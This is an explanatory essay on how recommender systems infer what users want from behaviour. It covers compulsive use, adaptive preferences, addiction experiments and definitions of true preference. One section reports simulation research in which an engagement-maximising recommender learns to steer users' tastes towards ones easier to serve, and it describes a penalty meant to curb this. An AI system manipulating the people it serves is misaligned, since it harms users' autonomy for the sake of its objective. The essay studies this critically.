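There is no B1. If the system's list only leaves things out, it can't contain a best option that the person lacked.

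In the film example, the service wrongly infers that the viewer rejected a. If a is really her favourite, the example belongs to B2. If b is her favourite, it belongs to A2, and the mistake does little harm because she would have rejected a anyway.

B3 is by far the most harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option on the system's list. For example, a reader in a waiting room notices a celebrity story in her feed and reads it because her only alternative is staring at the wall. The system doesn't count staring at the wall as an option, but it does count two investigative reports further down that she never saw and would have loved. It therefore concludes that the celebrity story is the best of the three articles for her, when it is actually the worst.

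The simulations were small, with 24 runs per class. The median regret was zero in every class, and a few very bad runs, the worst with a regret of 24.7, account for much of B3's high average. Freedman and colleagues also chose most of the option sets at random, but people don't overlook options at random. When they instead simulated a person who considered only routes ending at the goal, the robot learned badly, with a regret of 0.666.

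"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" suggests that designers assume users have too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst kind of error about users' options less likely. A feed would then have to include things users could be doing outside the app, such as sleeping or reading a book, among their options. Some risk of that error would remain, because the system can still think a user rejected items that she never noticed.

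When someone does something that isn't on a robot's list of possible actions, the robot can detect that the list is wrong. A feed can rarely do this, because it records choices among the items it displayed. If a user puts down her phone to read a book, the feed records only that the session ended.

### People who like none of the choices

A person's choice doesn't show what she would have picked from a better set of options, even when a system has an exact record of the options she considered. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, discuss this problem in school admissions. Some American cities ask families to rank public schools, and an algorithm then assigns children to schools based partly on the rankings.

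Suppose a family wants a well-funded school within walking distance, and there isn't one. They might rank a good school an hour away above a struggling one nearby. If their child gets a place at the distant school, the school-assignment algorithm has given them their first choice. Officials could report that most families got their first choice even if most of those families wanted something the city doesn't offer.

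Robertson and Salehi argue that when good school places are scarce, satisfying individual preferences as fully as possible may hold back progress towards a fairer system. They consider rankings useful but want people to take a fuller part in the decision. A family that could speak at a planning meeting might ask for better funding for the local school, which it cannot do by ranking existing schools.

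A recommender system that asks users which of two videos they prefer will always get an answer, even if they dislike both. A "neither" button would at least record the dislike. To find out what is missing, the platform could look at searches that return nothing useful, or ask users an open question. But a recommender can only reorder what creators have made, so a user who wants reporting on her town council will still go without if nobody covers it.

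### Preferences that shrink to fit

After enough time without local news, that user may stop wanting it. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. For Elster, the change happens without the person intending or noticing it. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less and from trying two things and learning which one prefers.

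The Indian economist Amartya Sen thought that such adaptation made people's own reports an unreliable guide to how well off they were. He cited a survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, yet allocating medical care by these answers would have favoured the widowers.

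The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concluded that governments should guarantee everyone certain basic opportunities, including health and education, whether or not people currently ask for them.

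In *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'* (2001), a comment on Sen's work, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains why this is awkward for economics. She writes that economists use the single idea of preference to explain what people do, to measure how well their lives are going, and to define what it is rational for them to do. The students in the TikTok experiment show how these uses can conflict. Each acts rationally by staying, and her behaviour suggests that she likes the app, yet she would be better off if it vanished.

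Anderson also argues that what is rational for people to do depends partly on who they take themselves to be. A student who asks "What should I do?" stays on TikTok, but if she and her friends ask "What should we do?", they have a reason to leave together. If an app records each person's behaviour separately, its data show only how people answer the first question.

Sen responded that economists need several notions of preference. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that choices alone don't reveal preferences, but would keep a single notion and study the many factors that shape people's preferences. On that view, a user who has given up on local news does now prefer celebrity stories, and the platform should ask how she came to prefer them instead of looking for a second, hidden preference.

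The main objection to acting on any of this is that it is paternalistic. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, a blog post from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, contrasts Sen's position with the liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. If an outsider may dismiss a choice as the product of bad circumstances, it is hard to say which choices the outsider must accept. An engineer who thinks viewers would prefer documentaries if they had better lives may be attributing his or her own taste to them.

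An outsider may also misread the choice. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued in 2002 that women who keep to restrictive customs often see the drawbacks clearly and comply because they would be worse off if they refused. On her account, these women are making the best of poor options rather than adapting their preferences to them, so an outsider who tries to correct their thinking has misunderstood the problem.

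Nussbaum responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing to guarantee people opportunities that they are free to decline. Someone with enough food can still choose to fast. A recommender could do something similar by offering local news again from time to time and letting users ignore it. This would also be a rough test of whether users had adapted to its absence, since Elster expected adaptive preferences to reverse when the options improve. But the result would be hard to interpret, because a user who starts reading local news after a month of seeing it may have recovered an old interest or developed a new one through exposure.

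## How can compulsive use be told apart from preference?

Someone can know what an app offers, be free to close it, have something better to do, and still keep watching for another hour. Economists call this a self-control problem, meaning that people do more of something today than they would have chosen in advance. An hour of viewing that someone wanted and an hour that she regrets look the same in a platform's records.

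Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. In their model, a feed operator who wants only to make users happy, but can see only how long they stay, can still make them worse off.

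### A model with two systems

The model divides the user's decisions between two systems. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective and decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may later keep her there. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, although people disagree about which system's preferences should count.

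Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **Value (v)** is what system 2 gets from an average item while it is still interested.
- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Once its interest ends, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which then carries the user on to the next item before she has thought about leaving.
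- **The outside option (W)** is what she could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. The user watches one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of items is therefore

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

and each gives her an average net benefit of v − W. In the second phase she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, another with probability p², and so on, which gives an expected number of

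p + p² + … = p/(1 − p)

Each of these costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

Expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both use and utility are zero.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. Ana follows a series of cooking lessons, while Ben opens the app to see a friend's holiday clips and then can't stop scrolling.

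| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Span (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0 | 8/9 |
| Items wanted | 10 | 2 |
| Items not wanted | 0 | 8 |
| **Total items** | **10** | **10** |
| **Utility** | 10 × 1 = **10** | (2 × 1) − (8 × 1) = **−6** |

The platform records ten items for each of them. But Ben must have underestimated moreishness, because he would have stayed away if he had known its true value. If he thinks it is only 0.5, he expects one unwanted item and a utility of 1, so he opens the app.

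Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can forecast their own utility accurately, so nobody in their model does as badly as Ben on average. But a user can still gain nothing from a long session. With a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 5/6, she expects five items she wants and five she doesn't, and her utility is zero.

### Why longer sessions can be good or bad news

Platforms usually test a change by showing it to some users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Suppose the current content has a span of 0.8 and no moreishness, so the average session is five items and the utility is 5. One team finds content that holds people's interest for longer, raising the span to 5/6, which lengthens sessions to six items and raises utility to 6. Another team makes the content more moreish, raising p to 0.5, which also lengthens sessions to six items but lowers utility to 4. The two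 changes are equally successful when judged by session length.

Moreish content isn't always bad. Good jokes, for example, may make a science video both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile. The table below keeps the span at 0.8 and compares content whose value stays at 2 with content whose value rises with its moreishness (v = 2 + p).

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility if value stays at 2 | Utility if value rises with p |
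|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 14, if she opens the app | She stays away | 0.5 |

When value rises too, moving from 0 to 0.5 helps the user and moving from 0.5 to 0.9 hurts her, even though sessions get longer throughout.

If a platform's content becomes more moreish but no more valuable, sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the level of moreishness that maximises session length leaves her with a utility of exactly zero. Any further increase makes her leave, which may help explain why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

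Longer sessions can also be bad for users who are not impulsive. If one short video would have shown someone how to fix a tap, a series of five keeps her watching for longer and helps her less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises use is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value.

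A platform therefore needs evidence besides session length. It could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also suggest a break during a session. Ana would carry on afterward because she is still interested, but Ben would probably leave because the break gives system 2 a chance to act. Finally, the platform could track how many people open the app. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, that suggests the content is becoming more moreish.

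The number of recommendations on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. More options let system 2 find something better, but make it more likely that system 1 will choose instead. Even so, Kleinberg and colleagues found a case in which more options led to less use and higher utility, because the user became more selective for fear of getting drawn in.

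The model is theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate its quantities for any real platform. The model also treats each session separately, so watching a lot today doesn't make the user want more tomorrow. For this reason, the paper distinguishes moreishness from addiction.

### Separating value from temptation

On a service like Netflix, which film someone picks may matter more than session length. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item two scores for each user: enrichment (u), which is what the user really wants to get from it, and temptation (t), which is its immediate appeal. The first DVD that one of the three researchers ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts almost four hours. The researcher returned it unwatched four months later and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

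In their model, people pick the option with the highest choice score, and their ratings depend on a different mixture of the same two quantities:

Choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × t

Rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × t

The weights c and f lie between 0 and 1. The method relies on f being larger than c, meaning people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible because rating usually involves more reflection.

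Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75. A documentary has a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 7, while a prank video has a choice score of 6.5 and a rating score of 3.5. Solving the two equations for each item gives the documentary an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 4, and the prank video an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. The viewer picks the prank video, but the documentary would have enriched her more. If f and c were equal, the two equations would be identical, and no amount of data could separate enrichment from temptation.

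A real platform doesn't know the weights and has to estimate them along with everything else. Anwar and colleagues need several kinds of information and a few assumptions to do this:

- The platform must know what it recommended each time, what the user chose, and when she chose something outside the platform.
- It must have ratings that it can convert into rating scores.
- The choice scores of outside options must follow a known statistical distribution, and must be independent of how enriching those options are.
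- The platform must know how enriching the outside options are on average, perhaps from a short survey.

The last requirement matters because recommending the most enriching item can be a mistake. Suppose a viewer's usual alternative has an enrichment value of 3. If the platform suggests a demanding film worth 8, she has a 20% chance of watching it, so her expected enrichment is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4. An easier film worth 6, which she has a 70% chance of watching, gives her 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1 and is the better suggestion. But if her alternative is revising for an exam, worth 9, the demanding film gives her 8.8 and the easier one 6.9. The platform should then suggest the film she is less likely to watch, or nothing at all.

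Anwar and colleagues tested the method only in simulations, where it beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the platform's items were generally more enriching than the alternatives, even the click-based recommender beat the ratings-based one, because it kept people away from those alternatives.

One simulation used real film ratings from the MovieLens website. But MovieLens has no record of what people chose from a list of recommendations, so the researchers simulated the choices and assumed that the ratings measured pure enrichment. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show that people behave this way. Ratings also have problems, such as a tendency to drift towards whatever prediction the platform displays.

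### Return visits as evidence

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking at when people return instead of at their ratings. It argues that people who found a visit useful will keep returning, while the pull of a visit that only made them want more soon fades.

They model this with a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use for earthquakes, because one event makes another more likely for a while. The rate at which a user arrives at time t is

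λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit regardless of past visits, and the sum covers every past visit, each at a time s. Each visit adds an impulsive pull (subscript 1) and a pull from utility (subscript 2). Each α is the strength of a pull, measured as the expected number of further visits it directly triggers, and depends on what she saw. The βs determine how quickly the pulls fade, and β₁ is larger than β₂ because the impulsive pull fades faster.

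In most of the experiments, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the time unit is a day and α₁ equals α₂, the impulsive pull is four times as strong as the pull of usefulness immediately after a visit, but only a fifth as strong a day later. Visits soon after a session therefore mostly reflect what was moreish, and later visits mostly reflect what was useful. The platform can estimate the user's taste for each by comparing the content of sessions that preceded quick returns with the content of those that preceded later ones.

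Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the pull of compulsion from the pull of preference. Sessions must vary enough to reveal the user's tastes, and the two pulls must fade at different rates. When the researchers set the two rates equal, their estimates of the user's tastes had very large errors. What the user sees must also not depend on when she visited before, which is hard to ensure in a feed that learns from every visit.

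All the data were synthetic. The experiment on fading rates used 1,024 histories of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. A platform could pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests, but it would then have to know which users are similar.

The method's greatest weakness is that people also return out of habit. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and if a habit fades slowly, the method will count the visits it causes as utility. They cite evidence that satisfaction and long-term retention tend to go together, so on average return visits may still be a better guide to what users want than watch time. But a return visit doesn't always show preference, since the students who wished TikTok would disappear from campus also kept coming back to it.

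### An experiment on digital addiction

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much of people's app use comes from habit and how much from poor self-control, and they define addiction as the combination of the two. Habit formation means that using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow. This isn't a problem in itself, since practising the guitar can be habit-forming too.

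Their model represents habit as a stock, s, that grows with use, x, and decays over time:

s (next period) = ρ × (s + x)

The closer ρ is to 1, the longer the effects of past use last. To represent temptation, the model adds γx to the benefit people perceive at the moment of use, but not when they plan ahead. If γ is greater than zero, they use the app more than they intended.

The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, so some people got both and some got neither.

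The bonus treatment paid people to use the six apps less for three weeks. They received $50 for every hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 per hour of use avoided. While the payments lasted, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Their use probably stayed lower because the bonus had weakened a habit.

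The limit treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Although they received no money for doing so, 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their normal use and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. When the researchers offered to buy back the limits, the average person wanted $4.20 to give them up for three weeks.

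With the limits, people moved about 12 of the 22 minutes to other apps on their phones. Both treatments reduced the symptoms of addiction that people reported, such as losing sleep or using the phone mindlessly. Their effects on overall wellbeing were small, and Allcott and colleagues could not distinguish the limits' effect from zero.

The researchers' main estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, comes from their model rather than directly from the experiment. They took the 22-minute reduction as a conservative measure of the direct effect of temptation, then added the effect of habit, because someone who scrolls less today will want to scroll less tomorrow. In the model, the total reduction is 48 minutes a day once use settles at its new level. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief published by the Brookings Institution, they still put the share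 of use caused by self-control problems at about one-third.

The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how habits decay and how people respond to prices. The participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, when many had more free time, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. If friends' use makes an app more attractive, the effect of self-control problems across the population could be larger. The evidence that people overuse these apps is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact share. A platform also can't use the 31% to work out which videos to stop recommending, because it is an average over people and apps and doesn't identify the minutes people regret.

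People predicted their use better than Ben did. The control group underestimated it by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Most people seem to know roughly how much they will scroll, even if they would like to scroll less.

### Could heavy use be rational?

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even an addict may be carrying out a consistent plan. In their theory, past consumption changes how much a person enjoys the next dose, and she takes this into account from the start. Someone might begin smoking knowing that it will be hard to stop, because she expects the pleasure to outweigh the later harm. On this view, a heavy user of an app would be getting what she wants, given her history, and the platform would be right to treat her use as a preference.

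The theory is harder to refute than it seems. It can explain why people quit cold turkey, so sudden departures don't show that a user was driven by system 1. But it makes two predictions that Allcott and colleagues could check. One is that a person with no self-control problem should not give up money for a limit on her own future choices, yet 58% of those asked were willing to give up at least some. Some participants may have wanted to please the researchers, but that doesn't easily explain why so many kept their limits for weeks.

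The other prediction is that people who plan rationally will start cutting down as soon as they learn about the bonus, to weaken the habit before the payments start. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began, and people did use the apps for about 5 minutes a day less during that time. But this was only 12% of the reduction that the model predicts for people who fully take future habits into account. Most of it also came soon after the announcement, whereas planners should have cut down most just before the payments began. Yet the same people predicted quite accurately that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they understood that the habit existed but mostly failed to act on it.

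Another objection is that "addiction" is the wrong word for most media use. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but neither it nor the American Psychiatric Association lists social media addiction as a diagnosis. Joël Billieux and colleagues, in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (2015), warned that researchers can turn almost any enjoyable activity into a disorder by adapting the criteria for drug addiction.

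The survey in the 2020 experiment gives some support to this objection. Its questions came partly from an existing scale for Facebook addiction, and 41% of participants reported often or always having at least one of the more severe symptoms, such as withdrawal or conflict. But on average, only 11% reported having each symptom that often, and 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people have experiences consistent with addiction and many others don't.

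A platform that wants to know what its users prefer doesn't have to decide whether compulsive use is a medical disorder. A person who scrolls twenty minutes longer than she intended every night probably has no disorder, but those twenty minutes are still poor evidence of what she wants.

### What courts and regulators have found

Regulators and courts have begun to judge the design of these products. In February 2026 the European Commission said in a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. TikTok rejected the findings. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

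In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and the companies said they would appeal. The verdict concerned harm to one person, so it doesn't establish how many other users are addicted.

In September 2025, a US federal appeals court refused to block most of a California law that restricts "addictive feeds" for children. The case was about free speech, and the court did not have to decide how addictive the feeds are.

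The Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long children spend on it at night. Agarwal and colleagues would treat some of these return visits as evidence that the app was useful. To tell which interpretation is right for a particular person, a platform would need to know whether she had planned to come back.

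## Is there a true preference to find, and can behaviour alone identify it?

Suppose a user returns to a platform and, when asked, says she hadn't planned to. The platform still has to decide whether her plans or her visit show what she really wanted. For a preference to be true, the person must be informed, free to choose and able to act on reflection. These conditions can conflict, and writers disagree about which matters most.

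### Four definitions and one viewer

An informed preference is what a person would choose if she knew all the relevant facts. A reflective preference is what she would choose after thinking it over calmly.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote about the desires people have about their own desires. A smoker who has a first-order desire for a cigarette may also have a second-order desire to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt thought that people who keep failing to act on the desires they endorse are estranged from themselves. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses this idea to argue that recommender systems can make it harder for people to be authentic.

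In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for judging what is better for a person without speculating about her mind. The rule uses only her choices and the circumstances of each one, such as the time of day or how a screen presents the options. Under this rule, one option is better for her than another if she never picks the second when both are available. An analyst can first discard choices made under unsuitable conditions, such as when she misunderstood what was on offer.

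The four definitions can give different answers for the same person. Leila watches home makeover videos at 11 p.m. She knows what they are like and how tired she will be in the morning, so more information wouldn't change her choice. If she stopped to think about it, she would go to bed. She would also like to be someone who enjoys political documentaries, although she finds them dull. Every afternoon she queues one up for the evening, and every night she skips it and watches a makeover video.

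| Definition | What Leila truly prefers |
|---|---|
| Informed preference | Makeovers |
| Reflective preference | Going to bed |
| Second-order desire | Documentaries |
| Bernheim and Rangel, counting every choice | No ranking of makeovers and documentaries |
| Bernheim and Rangel, discarding late-night choices | Documentaries |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the two kinds of video only after someone decides which choices to discard. An analyst who thinks people plan too virtuously could discard the afternoon choices instead, and the rule would then rank makeovers higher.

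In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) raise a similar problem for definitions that rely on information and reflection. Some people want their choices to be calm and well informed, while others feel that their real wishes come out in emotional moments. Franklin and colleagues call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. They argue that we can't say what a person would want under ideal conditions without consulting her meta-preferences about which conditions are ideal. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so Leila's faint wish to like documentaries wouldn't justify filling her feed with them.

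An adaptive preference, which a person has lowered to match what seems attainable, could pass all four tests. For example, someone who gave up on local news years ago may be well informed, content on reflection and consistent in ignoring it.

### What a choice leaves out

Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that we can't infer a person's motive from their choice alone, even when the choice is free and well informed. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you act because you think something is right even if you gain nothing from it. Someone who watches a long report about a famine out of duty has not shown that she enjoys such reports. Sen thought economists would also need other evidence, including introspection and discussion.

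Brown applies the objection to a feed. A user skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy videos like the second, or it may have caught her eye without her preferring it to the first. She may think it was a waste of time and wish she had seen more like the first, or more of something else. She may have hate-watched it, or she may not have been watching at all because her spouse had started talking to her.

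Brown concludes that recommenders that rely on such signals frustrate users' second-order desires by design. This is a little overstated, because interruptions by a spouse are accidents that should average out over hundreds of videos, and hate-watching may leave other traces, such as angry comments. A user who regularly watches videos she considers a waste of time is harder to detect, because her record can look just like that of someone who loves them.

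### Preferences formed by the question

Leila may not have a settled preference for any definition to find. If people do have one before anyone asks, two reasonable ways of asking should put the options in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
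|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets with imaginary stakes, each pair containing a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Students had reported preferences just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

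Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. Starting from $16 leads to a higher price than starting from $4. Students priced the long shots at $3.56 more than their average value, and the safe bets at 7 cents less. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more.

The pattern also appeared among gamblers playing with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a version of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, including seven professional dealers, completed the game. They chose the safe bet 229 times and priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81%). When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 10% of the time.

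Gamblers may ask high prices for bets out of habit, or because they would rather play than sell. To check this, the game included bets that lose money on average, which players could pay to avoid. If either motive explained the high prices, players would have offered too little to avoid these bets. Instead, they offered too much to avoid the long shots, which carried the larger possible losses. Players chose a losing long shot over a safer losing bet 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76%) they offered more to avoid the long shot.

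A recommender can run into the same problem if a viewer picks one film when she sees two side by side but gives the other a higher rating when she judges each separately. The platform can't assume that one answer is her preference and the other a mistake.

But these experiments don't prove that people have no preferences until someone asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed the pairs to produce reversals and kept the average values close. If the long shot had paid $400, few people would have hesitated. The method of asking probably matters most when options are close or hard to compare.

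Brown accepts that some desires form only in response to a question. A lawyer may start wanting to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Brown thinks the new desire will make her happy only if she knows what sort of work suits her. A constructed preference can therefore be well or badly founded, even if it had no earlier preference to match.

### When the recommender changes the preference

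Recommendations can also lead people to new desires. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. Brown welcomes such self-discovery but warns that people may misunderstand why a system shows them certain content. In one imagined case, a progressive Muslim woman in London concludes from her feed that she behaves like a religious conservative and begins to avoid her relatives, although the system may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood.

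A recommender may also have an incentive to change what people want. Some tastes are easier to serve, perhaps because more content is available or because people who have them respond more predictably. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement can increase it by moving users towards those tastes, even if no engineer intended this.

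They demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. All the users started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, and had users drift towards tastes that the users expected the feed to satisfy. One recommender was myopic, meaning it considered only the user's immediate response. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps.

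The long-term recommender pulled users away from their starting tastes and into one part of the circle. The myopic one did the same, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues then valued the items users had chosen by three standards: users' tastes at the time, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
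|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty works by training the system on the sum of the three values instead of on engagement alone. Suppose one video is worth 8 to a user as she is now, 1 to her as she was at the start, and 2 to her as she would have been after a random feed, for a total of 11. The system favours a video worth 6, 5 and 5, which totals 16. The random feed stands in for how her tastes would have changed without a recommender.

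The researchers trained the penalised system to do well in the last two columns, so its results there aren't surprising. Its engagement is more informative, at 30% below that of the unpenalised long-term system but only about 8% below that of the myopic one. A platform that earns money from engagement has a reason not to adopt the penalty.

A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from what simulated users had seen and chosen. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised long-term system's total as 8.91, when it was 6.33.

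The simulation shows that the incentive can have this effect, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

Experiments on people show that what a system displays can influence them. For example, users who see a predicted rating give ratings closer to it, though perhaps without any lasting change in taste. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. But researchers who gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election found no significant change in political polarisation. None of these experiments tested whether a recommender would learn to change people's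 tastes because doing so raised engagement.

This would also be hard to detect from ordinary records. Ashton and Franklin point out that if a system's predictions improve, it may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its goal.

### Does every remedy need meta-preferences?

Carroll and colleagues' penalty can discourage changes that users want. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Similarly, a listener who wants to develop a taste for jazz might benefit from a sequence that starts with accessible songs. Random songs might never give her that taste, so the recommender would incur the penalty for helping her.

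Ashton and Franklin argue that only a user's meta-preferences can show which changes in her tastes she welcomes. They therefore find two other proposals unsatisfactory: serving people according to the tastes they would have had if they had never used the system, and stopping the algorithm from using changes in taste as a means to its goal.

Ashton and Franklin are right that a platform can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing something about what users want to want. But even without this knowledge, it can reduce the incentive to manipulate people, and they accept that the first of the two proposals removes that incentive. The jazz listener would lose a useful guide, but a cautious platform might reasonably accept that loss so that it no longer gains by steering her towards tastes that are easier to serve.

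Knowing people's meta-preferences wouldn't end manipulation either. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could try to change the meta-preferences themselves, and they leave open how easy that would be.

They suggest asking for users' consent before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The platform could also tell users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who has watched a few 1970s musicals can say that those were an exception. To ask for consent, the platform would have to predict a recommendation's effect, which is difficult. Users' answers might also depend on how the platform asked, as they did with the bets.

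How a preference changes can matter as much as what it changes to. Franklin and colleagues point out that a person may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about something, but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages.

### One record, many explanations

Even if a person's preferences are settled and never change, her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call her goals a reward function, R. A planner, p, is whatever turns those goals into actions, including all her biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she does in every possible situation:

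p(R) = π

An observer can see the policy but not the goals or the planner. Suppose a viewer has two possible actions after each video, to watch another or to stop. At night she always watches another, and in the morning she always stops. If stopping is worth 0, each row of this table explains what she does:

| Explanation | Value of another video at night | Value of another video in the morning | How she chooses |
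|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | −1 | Picks the better option |
| Perverse | −1 | 1 | Picks the worse option |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed routine |
| Tempted | −1 | −1 | Picks the better option in the morning but gives in to temptation at night |

All four explanations make the same predictions, so watching her for another thousand nights won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goals are compatible with any behaviour, because we can always posit a planner that ignores the person's goals and always produces the behaviour we observed.

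Unless a system makes assumptions about how a user chooses, anything it does on her behalf could be badly wrong. For some goals she might have, the loss would be at least half the largest possible loss.

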